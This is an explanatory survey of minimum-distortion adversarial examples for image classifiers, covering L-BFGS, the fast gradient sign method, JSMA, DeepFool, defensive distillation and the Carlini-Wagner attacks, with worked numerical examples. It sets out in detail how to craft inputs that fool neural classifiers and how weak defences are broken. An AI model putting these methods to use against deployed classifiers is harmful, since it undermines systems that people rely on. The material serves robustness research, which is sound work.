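# Minimum-distortion adversarial examples as upper bounds on robustness, from images to text

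## What the smallest adversarial change measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by the object they show or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Since 2013 researchers have known that a tiny change to an input, often one that no person would notice, can make an otherwise accurate classifier change its answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The size of the smallest change that alters the answer is a natural measure of how robust the classifier is at that input, with a larger size meaning greater robustness.

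That smallest change is very hard to compute exactly for neural networks of any size. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, cite a 2017 proof that the problem is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero. No known method solves NP-hard problems efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore search for adversarial examples, each of which gives an upper bound on the smallest change, or prove that none exists within some distance, which gives a lower bound. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, described both approaches and warned that an upper bound from weak attacks may be of little use.

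### Scores, margins and boundaries

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers. For a grey-scale image, the list holds one brightness value per pixel, usually from 0 to 1. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, without changing which class ranks first.

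Suppose the network predicts class c for the original input x. The margin at any input x′ is the logit of c minus the highest logit of any other class. It is positive at x, and wherever it is negative, the network predicts another class. The inputs with a margin of zero form the decision boundary around the region where the network predicts c.

A small example will serve for most of what follows. Let the input be a pair of numbers (a, b), let the classes be "yes" and "no", and let the logit of "yes" exceed the logit of "no" by

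s(a, b) = 3a + 4b − 10.

The prediction is "no" when the score s is negative and "yes" otherwise. At the point (4, 2), s = 12 + 8 − 10 = 10, so the prediction is "yes" with a margin of 10. The decision boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 10.

The logit margin does not measure an input's distance from the decision boundary. Multiplying every logit by 100 would raise a margin of 10 to 1,000 without moving the boundary or changing any prediction.

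### Distance and the robustness radius

Most work on images measures distortion, the distance between the original input and the changed one, with one of four Lp norms. L0 counts the coordinates that differ, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest single change. If three pixels change by 0.3, 0 and −0.4, the distortion is 2 in L0, 0.7 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 0.4 in L∞. These distances also depend on the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner use pixel values from 0 to 1, whereas *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) uses values from 0 to 255, so its threshold of 20 equals about 0.078 on the 0 to 1 scale. None of these norms matches human perception perfectly or carries over directly to text.

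Write d for the chosen distance and c(x) for the predicted class. An adversarial example for x is an allowed input x′, close to x, with c(x′) ≠ c(x). The robustness radius is

r(x) = inf { d(x, x′) : x′ is allowed and c(x′) ≠ c(x) }.

Here "inf" stands for infimum, the largest number that no member of the set falls below. We use it because a minimum may not exist. In the example, the boundary counts as "yes", so inputs classified "no" can be arbitrarily close to it, but none is the closest.

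Bastani and colleagues call this quantity pointwise robustness, and Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call it the minimum adversarial distortion. Conventions also differ slightly for inputs that the model already gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues give these a radius of zero, because an error needs no change. The definition above compares x′ only with the model's own prediction, so a misclassified input can have a large radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a proof of stability around a confident mistake therefore guarantees only that the model makes the same mistake on nearby inputs.

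For the linear example, the radius can be computed exactly. Changing a by u and b by v changes the score by 3u + 4v. The gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate, is (3, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of L2 length t can therefore alter the score by at most 5t. The score has to fall by 10, so t must be at least 2. The L2 radius is exactly 2, because a step of that length directly against the gradient leads from (4, 2) to (2.8, 0.4), where the score is zero, and any further step in that direction changes the prediction to "no".

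For other Lp norms, the radius of a linear classifier is the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the gradient, which is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1 (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

| Distance | Largest change in score per unit of distance | Radius at (4, 2) | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 2.5 | (4, −0.5) |
| L2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 2 | (2.8, 0.4) |
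| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | about 1.43 | about (2.57, 0.57) |

Under L1, the smallest adversarial change alters only b, the more sensitive coordinate. Under L∞, both coordinates can move by the full amount without increasing the norm of the change. The L0 radius, which the formula does not cover, is 1, since changing either coordinate alone can move the point across the line. The model and the point are the same in every case, so readers need to know the norm to interpret a radius.

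### The two-sided inequality

Suppose that a search has returned an adversarial example z, and that a proof has established that every allowed input within distance ℓ of x keeps the prediction c(x). Then

ℓ ≤ r(x) ≤ d(x, z).

The right-hand half follows from the definition. The radius is the infimum of the distances from x to all allowed inputs with a different prediction. Since z is such an input, d(x, z) is one of these distances, and the infimum can't exceed any of them. The upper bound is equally valid whether z was found by a sophisticated algorithm, a lucky guess or manual editing.

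The left-hand half holds because the proof shows that every member of the set is greater than ℓ. This makes ℓ a lower bound of the set, so the infimum, which is the greatest lower bound, is at least ℓ.

A search that finds no adversarial example gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the smallest adversarial change. There is no example to set an upper bound, and there is no lower bound because the search tried only finitely many inputs and may have missed an adversarial one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make this point in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* about defences that spoil the gradients an attacker relies on. An attack on such a defence may fail even though the space of adversarial changes is as large as before.

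In the linear example, take a crude search that changes only a. It must lower a by 10/3, so it reports an L2 distance of about 3.33. Now take a crude proof. Its author does not know that the score changes by at most 5 per unit of L2 distance, but can show that it changes by at most 6. The score then cannot reach zero within 10/6, or about 1.67. Weng and colleagues prove the general version: for each rival class, divide the gap between the two logits by a limit on how fast that gap can change, and take the smallest result. Together, the search and the proof give

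1.67 ≤ 2 ≤ 3.33.

Without the exact formula, we would know only that the radius lies between the lower and upper bounds. Here the proven lower bound is much closer to the radius than the upper bound found by search, but neither bound shows this on its own. The slope limit must also be valid. Dividing by 4 would give 2.5, which is larger than the radius and so is not a lower bound.

### Conditions on the example

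An upper bound is valid only if z is an allowed input and the model classifies it differently from the original input, and mistakes about either are easy to make.

Pixel brightness cannot drop below zero. If a and b obey the same rule, the nearest L1 boundary point in the table, (4, −0.5), is not a valid input. The smallest allowed change lowers b to 0 and a to about 3.33, for a total of 2.67. A search without this rule would report 2.5, which is below the true radius and therefore not a valid upper bound. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by restricting the search to images whose values stay between 0 and 1. A lower bound proved without the rule remains valid, because a proof that covers all lists of real numbers also covers any allowed subset of them.

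The second condition fails most easily through rounding. Image files store brightness in whole steps, so suppose that a and b must also be whole numbers. The crude search stops just short of a = 0.67, and rounding gives the point (1, 2), where the score is 1 and the prediction is "yes" again, so the point is no longer an adversarial example. The network in use can also differ from the one on paper. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, a function with exact real parameters, from the deployed one. The safe procedure is to put the input into its final form, run it through the actual model with its actual preprocessing, and only then measure the distance.

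### What a search looks for

An untargeted search succeeds with any change of prediction. A targeted search succeeds only if the model predicts a particular class t, for instance if it labels a stop sign as a speed limit. Each target has its own radius, and Bastani and colleagues write the untargeted radius as the smallest of these. So a successful targeted search always gives a valid upper bound on the untargeted radius, though perhaps a loose one. But a proof that no nearby input reaches class t does not rule out nearby inputs that reach other classes.

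Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted search as a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every target and keeping the closest result. Trying every target takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, so for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they sampled 100 targets per image. Scionis and colleagues aim some of their runs at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes and count any resulting change of prediction as a success.

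Searches also differ in what they hold fixed, and *AttackBench* (2024) describes the two resulting optimisation problems. A fixed-budget attack searches within a maximum distance ε for the input that makes the model as wrong as possible. A minimum-distortion attack searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The second problem is harder, partly because the prediction has either changed or not, which gives a gradient method no slope to follow.

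If an attack with a fixed budget ε succeeds, the radius is at most ε, but a failed attack gives no bound on the radius. In the linear example, with an L2 budget of 2.5, the search that changes only a can lower a to 1.5, where the score is still 2.5. The search fails even though there are adversarial examples just past distance 2.

### From single inputs to a curve

A radius describes robustness at a single input. The usual summary over many inputs is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and continues to classify correctly under every allowed change of size up to ε. Minimum-distortion attacks estimate robust accuracy for all values of ε at once. Each input that the model already gets wrong has distance 0, and every other input has the distance of the closest adversarial example found. The estimated robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose distance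 exceeds ε.

If the distances found for five test images are 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.2, the estimated robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, which is the ordinary accuracy. It falls to 60% at 0.5, 40% at 1, 20% at 2 and zero from 2.2 onwards. Each distance found is at least as large as the image's true radius, so the estimated curve never lies below the true one, and a better search can lower it but not raise it.

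Proofs give a lower bound on the same curve. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) gives both bounds at a single budget. If attacks succeed on a share E of the inputs, the robust share is at most 1 − E and at least the share that a verifier proves safe. For example, if attacks break 40 of 100 inputs, including those already misclassified, and a verifier proves 45 safe, true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%.

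Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed reporting whole curves because a single budget can mislead. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested this by comparing four training methods meant to improve robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. At an L∞ budget of 1/255, adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made against it, did best, with errors on 38% of images under attack. At 8/255 it came last, with 92%, while a model trained with a robust loss had 73%. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed from three major conferences gave results for only one budget. Six years later, Scionis and colleagues found the same instability in 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 of which moved by at least five places in the ranking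 as the L2 budget varied.

### Why upper bounds do not rank models

Crossing curves would be a problem even with exact radii, and upper bounds add another. If the closest adversarial example found for model A is nearer than the closest one found for model B, A may still be more robust, because B's true radius may lie far below its upper bound.

Running the same search on both models can still rank them incorrectly. Let A be the linear model above, and let B have the score a + 10b − 14, which is also 10 at the point (4, 2). Changing only a gives a distance of 3.33 for A and 10 for B, so B looks three times as robust. But B's gradient has length √101, about 10.05, so its true L2 radius is just under 1, about half that of A. The search misses this because it never changes b, the coordinate to which B is most sensitive.

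Bastani and colleagues saw this in practice when they took a network that recognises handwritten digits and trained it further on adversarial examples from an earlier search method. The new network was more robust than the original when measured by that method, but not when measured by their own, more accurate search, because it had learned to resist only the earlier method.

Proving that model A is less robust than model B at an input requires an upper bound for A that lies below a certified lower bound for B. Two upper bounds cannot prove this, however much computation went into them. Scionis and colleagues overlook this when they advise attacking a new model with little computation and an established one thoroughly, then rejecting the new model if its curve already lies below the other. They reason that more searching could only lower the new model's curve further, but it could lower the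 established model's curve as well. Their rule is a reasonable way to save computing time when the thorough attack is known to come close to the true radii, but it does not prove which model is more robust.

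## 2013 to 2016: the first search methods

How close an upper bound comes to the radius depends on the search that produced it. Some early searches looked for the closest adversarial example, while others were designed for speed or to change as few pixels as possible. This section covers the methods published between December 2013 and July 2016 that later searches on neural networks extended or replaced. Research on deceiving classifiers is older, and Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to 2004 in *Wild Patterns*, where they call 2014 a mistaken start date.

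### A penalty in place of a constraint

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest L2 change r that makes a network assign x + r to a chosen class, with every pixel staying between 0 and 1. They replaced the yes-or-no condition on the class with a loss, a number that falls smoothly as the network gives the chosen class more probability. They then minimised

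c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r)

over all changes that kept the pixels in range. Their loss was cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the chosen class's probability, which Carlini and Wagner later found to be a poor choice. Their solver was box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients and respects upper and lower limits on each variable.

The weight c sets how strongly the search penalises distance. In the linear example from the previous section, the score is 10 at (4, 2) and falls by at most 5 per unit of L2 distance. Suppose, for simplicity, that the loss is the score itself and the distance is squared, as it is in Carlini and Wagner's restatement of the method. The best change then has the length u that minimises cu² + 10 − 5u, which is u = 2.5/c. With c = 2.5, the search stops at distance 1, short of the boundary. With c = 0.5, it goes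 to distance 5, far beyond the boundary. With c just below 1.25, it stops just past the true radius of 2.

The attack therefore solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c. As Szegedy and colleagues state the problem, the largest c that still changes the prediction gives the closest example. They write that they look for the minimum c that works, but that would be right only if c multiplied the loss.

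This procedure finds the exact minimum distortion when the loss is convex. Neural network losses are not convex, so the solver can stop at a local minimum, and the result is only an upper bound. The bounds were still small. For AlexNet, an early network for ImageNet photographs, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, the averages for six models ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, equivalent to L2 distances of about 1.6 to 3.9 (multiplying by √784 = 28).

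Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, whereas the search reduced accuracy to zero with changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Random sampling around an input would therefore have given a very loose upper bound on robustness.

### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS was too slow for training on large numbers of adversarial examples, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wanted something cheap enough for that. They treated the loss J for the correct class as if it were linear around x. If no pixel may change by more than ε, a linear loss rises most when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises it:

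x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x)).

The attack takes one gradient computation. For a linear classifier, the direction it finds is optimal. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on one such classifier, a logistic regression model that distinguished images of 3s from images of 7s, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25.

The user picks the step length ε beforehand, so the step may be too short to change the prediction or longer than necessary. In the linear example, ε = 1 leads to (3, 1), where the score is still 3, so the attack fails. With ε = 2 it leads to (2, 0) and succeeds, but the L∞ radius is only about 1.43. The bound is even looser in L2, because every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, even if the prediction would change without that. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image move by 0.25, the L2 distance is 7.

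Trying many values of ε fixes the length but not the direction, which can be wrong when the boundary curves. Let the score be

s(a, b) = a² + 2b − 1,

with "yes" for zero or more and "no" below zero, and let a and b be any real numbers. At (1, 2) the score is 4 and the gradient, (2a, 2), is (2, 2). The fast gradient sign method therefore moves to (1 − ε, 2 − ε), where the score is (2 − ε)². This is never negative, so the attack fails for every ε, although the L∞ radius is only 1.5. Something similar happens on real networks: Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, report that on some datasets the method could not fool a network on every image even with a very large ε.

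Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step with a small size α, computing a new gradient each time and clipping the result so that no pixel strayed more than ε from its original value:

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇J(xₙ))).

On the curved example with α = 0.1 and ε = 1.6, ten steps lead to (0, 1). The gradient there is (0, 2), so a does not change, and six more steps lower b to 0.4. The score is now −0.2, and the attack has found an adversarial example at distance 1.6, close to the radius of 1.5.

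Kurakin and colleagues compared the two forms on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3, a Google image classifier. They moved each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step. The single step halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, ε = 2, but a larger budget then brought almost no further gain until ε = 32. Accuracy approached zero only near ε = 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures. The iterated form did better at every budget below 48. (Kurakin and colleagues call every output an "adversarial image", even if the network still classifies it correctly.)

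Carlini and Wagner later tested both forms more fairly as distance measures by searching for the smallest ε that worked on each image. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest wrong class as the target, the average L∞ distance was 0.015 for the single step and 0.0078 for the iterated form. With a random target on ImageNet, the single step succeeded on 2% of images and the iterated form on 99%. When any wrong class would do on ImageNet, however, both averaged 0.004, about one brightness level. The single step gave a good bound there because the boundary was so close. Carlini and Wagner also note that the single step "was designed to be fast, rather than optimal", so its loose bounds elsewhere come more from using it for the wrong purpose than from a fault in the method.

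### JSMA and the number of changed pixels

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack that aims to keep the L0 distance small. Carlini and Wagner call it the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. The attack computes the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how fast each class's output changes with each pixel. For every pair of pixels, it uses this table to calculate α, the effect on the target class's output of brightening both, and β, the combined effect on all other classes. Among the pairs with positive α and negative β, it picks the one with the largest product −αβ, sets both pixels to full brightness, and excludes them from later steps. It then recomputes the Jacobian and repeats the process until the network predicts the target class or the attack reaches a limit on changed pixels.

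The attack uses pairs because few single pixels pass both tests. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has effects of 5 on the target and 0.1 on the other classes, so it fails the second test. Another pixel has effects of −0.5 and −6, so it fails the first. Their effects add up to α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair passes both.

On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues ran 270,000 targeted attacks, each allowed to change at most 14.5% of the pixels. The attacks succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or 32 out of 784. That average covers only successful attacks, so it leaves out the images that were hardest to attack.

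The search is greedy and never backtracks. A pixel that looked useful early on stays changed even if later changes make it unnecessary, so the count can exceed the L0 radius. Changing pixels in pairs can also raise the count. In the linear example, changing one coordinate is enough, but a method that changes two at a time gives a count of 2. Searching over pairs also requires a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack on Inception v3, whose inputs have 299 × 299 × 3 values, because each step would have required about 2³⁶ operations, nearly 70 billion.

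### DeepFool

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, returns to the smallest L2 change but needs neither a penalty weight nor a preset budget. It starts from the previous section's distance formula for a linear classifier, which is |f(x)|/‖w‖ for a score f(x) = w·x + b. The shortest way to the boundary, a flat plane, is the step

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

The score at x + r is zero because w·r equals −f(x). A neural network has no single w, but near any point its gradient can be used in its place. DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the plane where that approximation is zero, and repeats from there until the prediction changes.

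With several classes, there is one such plane for each rival class k. If c is the original prediction, the estimated distance to the plane is

|f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖,

and DeepFool steps to whichever plane is nearest. It can choose a different rival at the next step. For other Lp norms, the dual norm replaces the L2 norm in the denominator, as in the linear case.

Here are two steps on the curved example, s = a² + 2b − 1, starting from (1, 2):

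| Point | Score | Gradient | Estimated distance to boundary | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4 | (2, 2) | 4/√8 ≈ 1.41 | (−1, −1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 2) | 1/2 = 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 | none |

The search has reached the boundary, but the prediction there is still "yes", so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02. This gives the point (−0.02, 0.47), which has a score of about −0.06 and an L2 distance of about 1.84 from (1, 2).

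The nearest boundary point is at about (0.39, 0.42), a distance of 1.69 from the original input. DeepFool missed it because it chose the second step as the shortest move from (0, 1) to the plane, without taking the original input into account. Each step was perpendicular to its own plane, but their sum, (−1, −1.5), is not perpendicular to the boundary at (0, 0.5), as the shortest change would have to be. Moving along the boundary from (0, 0.5) towards larger a reduces the distance to (1, 2). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, though they believed its results were good approximations.

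In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested that belief on CIFAR-10 models by measuring the cosine of the angle between DeepFool's change and the gradient at its endpoint. A shortest change would score 1. The average was 0.89 for LeNet, a small early network, but 0.14 and 0.21 for two larger, more modern networks. They also found that many of DeepFool's changes still worked after being shrunk by nearly 10%, because the algorithm stops at the first point with a new prediction, which may lie well past the boundary. On one of the larger networks, DeepFool's median distance was 0.26, against 0.09 for their corrected version, so DeepFool's upper bound there was at least twice as large as necessary.

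### DeepFool against the earlier methods

In 2015, however, DeepFool gave the tightest bounds available. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average L2 change as a fraction of the image's own L2 length:

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
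| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | not run | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | not run | 0.047 |

L-BFGS found distances close to DeepFool's on two of the four networks where both ran, but it took at least 30 times as long. The fast gradient sign method's distances were larger partly because of the set-up. The method limits L∞, not L2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a single ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so images that needed only a small change received the same large one as the rest. When they measured distances in L∞ on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the fast gradient sign method's were about two to three times DeepFool's, compared with about four to five times in L2.

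The choice of attack also affected conclusions about training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the Network in Network model further on fast gradient sign examples and tracked its robustness with both the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the benefit and missed a drop in robustness that DeepFool detected after the first extra pass through the data.

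### What current solvers kept

None of the seven solvers that Scionis and colleagues used in 2026 dates from this period, but the solvers still use several of its ideas. One of them, their own APGDmin, sets its first search radius with DeepFool's linear distance estimate. It then takes gradient steps and projects each result back to within the current radius, which it shrinks after a success and enlarges after a failure. These steps come from projected gradient descent, which *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes as a simple refinement of the fast gradient sign method. None of the seven uses anything like JSMA's pixel-pair search, and for L0 Scionis and colleagues rely mainly on σ-zero, a gradient-based solver.

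In 2016, Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty used by Szegedy and colleagues but replaced the loss and the solver. Their attack succeeded on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped all the earlier methods.

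## 2016 and 2017: the Carlini-Wagner attacks

Defensive distillation is a way of training a network to resist adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from a technique for copying what a large network has learned into a smaller one. It relies on a number called the temperature, T, by which the softmax divides every logit before turning the logits into probabilities. If two classes have logits of 10 and 0, their probabilities are 0.99995 and 0.00005 at T = 1, but 0.52 and 0.48 at T = 100. The procedure has four steps:

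1. Train a first network on the usual labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on every training image at the same temperature and record the probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same size on these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the second network's temperature to 1 and put it to use.

To test the defence, Papernot and colleagues used JSMA, the pixel-pair search from the previous section, with a limit of 112 changed input values. They took 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine other classes. At T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while ordinary accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive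 Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

Papernot and colleagues also estimated how much an input has to change before the prediction changes. On MNIST, the average share of pixels that had to change rose from 1.55% to 14.08%, which they described as a 790% gain in robustness. But 14.08% of 784 pixels is about 110, just under the attack's limit of 112, so the figure may mostly reflect that limit.

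### Why the earlier attacks failed

Papernot and colleagues argued that distillation makes a network less sensitive to its input. For fixed logits, the derivatives of the softmax output shrink as the temperature T grows. They expected the low sensitivity to remain when T returns to 1, because the weights stay the same. They measured gradients up to 10³⁰ times smaller than before distillation, which seemed to support their argument.

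But training still rewards a probability close to 1 for the correct class, so a network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger to make up for the division. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for a distilled one. Setting T back to 1 removes the division, so these large logits saturate the softmax, and one probability is almost exactly 1 while the others are almost exactly 0.

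In the linear example, multiplying the logits by 100 raises the margin at (4, 2) to 1,000. The probability of "no" is then about 10⁻⁴³⁴, and the gradient of that probability has a length of about 10⁻⁴³². The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores both as zero. An attack that follows this gradient has no direction to move in, although the boundary has not moved and the L2 radius is still 2. Researchers call this gradient masking.

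Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS, DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the version of JSMA used in the distillation tests all failed for this reason. The attacks were vulnerable to the problem because they used the softmax output instead of the logits. DeepFool's distance formula, for instance, divides a score gap by the length of its gradient, so if the attack used the logits, scaling them by 100 would not change the distance.

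JSMA as first published does use the logits, but it also failed. It treats all logits as equally important, so it rejects a pixel that raises the target class by 10 if the same pixel raises the least likely class by 15, even though that class remains far too unlikely to be predicted. Carlini and Wagner think larger logits make this flaw worse. That can't be the full explanation, because multiplying every logit by the same number would leave JSMA's choice of pixels unchanged.

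In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence with small changes to JSMA. They used the softmax output, but divided the logits by T first, which restored the gradients. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On the distilled network, the attack reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network.

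Dividing by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distillation, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that a targeted form of the method can also get past distillation.

### From a constraint to a loss

Repairing one attack to work against one defence would not help against the next. In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner presented three new attacks, one each for L2, L0 and L∞. Their stated aim was to construct an upper bound on a network's robustness. In their talk on the paper, they put their warning about weak attacks more bluntly, with a slide that read "Robustness against weak attacks is useless".

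The attacks start from the problem of finding the closest valid image x′ that the network assigns to a target class t. Like Szegedy and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition on the class with a penalty, and minimised

d(x, x′) + c · f(x′).

The function f should be zero or less exactly when the network predicts t. Here c multiplies the penalty, whereas in the version by Szegedy and colleagues it multiplied the distance. A larger c therefore gives more weight to reaching the target class.

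Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of the objective function f on 1,000 MNIST attacks. This table gives the mean L2 distance and success rate for the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest one. The means include only successful attacks.

| Function | What it measures | Easiest | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Cross-entropy for t | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
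| f₂ | Highest other probability minus that of t, or 0 if negative | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f₃ | A smoothed f₂ | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f₄ | How far the probability of t falls short of 0.5 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f₅ | A logarithm of the probability of t | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f₆ | Highest other logit minus that of t, or 0 if negative | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
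| f₇ | A smoothed f₆ | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The printed formula for f₅, −log(2p − 2), where p is the probability of t, can't be right because 2p − 2 is never positive. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) admits that two of the paper's equations are wrong, though only by constants.

The logit margin, f₆, gave the best results overall. With a random target, f₂ has a lower mean distance, 3.22 against 3.47, but only because it failed on 56% of the attacks and the mean excludes failures. For the same reason, its mean falls as the targets get harder. Cross-entropy never failed in Carlini and Wagner's results, and its distances were 25% to 29% longer than the logit margin's, though they call it the worst of the seven functions. The functions that often failed, f₂ to f₄, are all built directly on softmax probabilities.

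The linear example, with its original logits, shows why the softmax causes trouble. If u is the distance travelled along the shortest path to the boundary, the distance term is u². The logit margin falls at a constant rate of 5 per unit of distance, so the search keeps moving as long as 5c is greater than 2u. The boundary is at u = 2, so any c above 0.8 is enough to reach it.

With f₄, the push comes from the slope of the probability of "no", which is about 0.0002 at the start and 1.25 at the boundary. Getting through the flat stretch near u = 0.2 takes a c of about 650, although 3.2 would be enough at the boundary. An oversized c does no harm when there is only one direction to move in, but with thousands of pixels, the search follows whichever direction lowers f fastest, almost regardless of distance. It may then end at an example farther away than necessary.

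Real networks behave in much the same way. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, so the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve. The gradient of f₁ averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about 500,000 times as large. The attack needed an average c of about a million for f₄.

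### Keeping pixels in range

Every pixel of x′ has to stay between 0 and 1. One way to ensure this is to clip the pixels after each step, but this can work poorly with optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps. Another is to put the clipping inside f, but then a pixel that has gone far past the limit has a derivative of zero, so the search has no gradient to move it back.

Carlini and Wagner instead gave each pixel i a new variable wᵢ, which can be any real number, and set

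x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. A brightness of 0.4 corresponds to w ≈ −0.20, and lowering w to −3 gives a brightness of about 0.0025. The search can then use any optimiser, including those that cannot enforce limits on pixel values. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, found equally good examples but took longer.

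A completely black pixel would need w = −∞. The published code (Carlini, 2016, *l2_attack.py*) avoids this by moving all pixel values very slightly towards mid-grey before it computes w. Even then, the brightness of a black pixel initially changes by only about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per unit of w. This matters for MNIST, where most pixels are black. Adam partly compensates, because it takes relatively larger steps in variables with small gradients.

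The tanh substitution did not clearly improve the results. With the logit margin and a random target, the mean distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside f. In 2022, Carlini estimated that each refinement had improved the attack by about 5%, and he judged the attack as a whole too complicated. He now prefers projected gradient descent, which clips after each step. Other researchers made that method standard soon after the Carlini-Wagner attack appeared.

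### The search over c

Like the method of Szegedy and colleagues, the attack requires finding a suitable c by trial. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but its results became worse as c grew. They therefore looked for the smallest c that worked. The resulting distance was within 5% of the best distance for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. These percentages compare the attack only with itself, so they don't show how close it came to the true radius.

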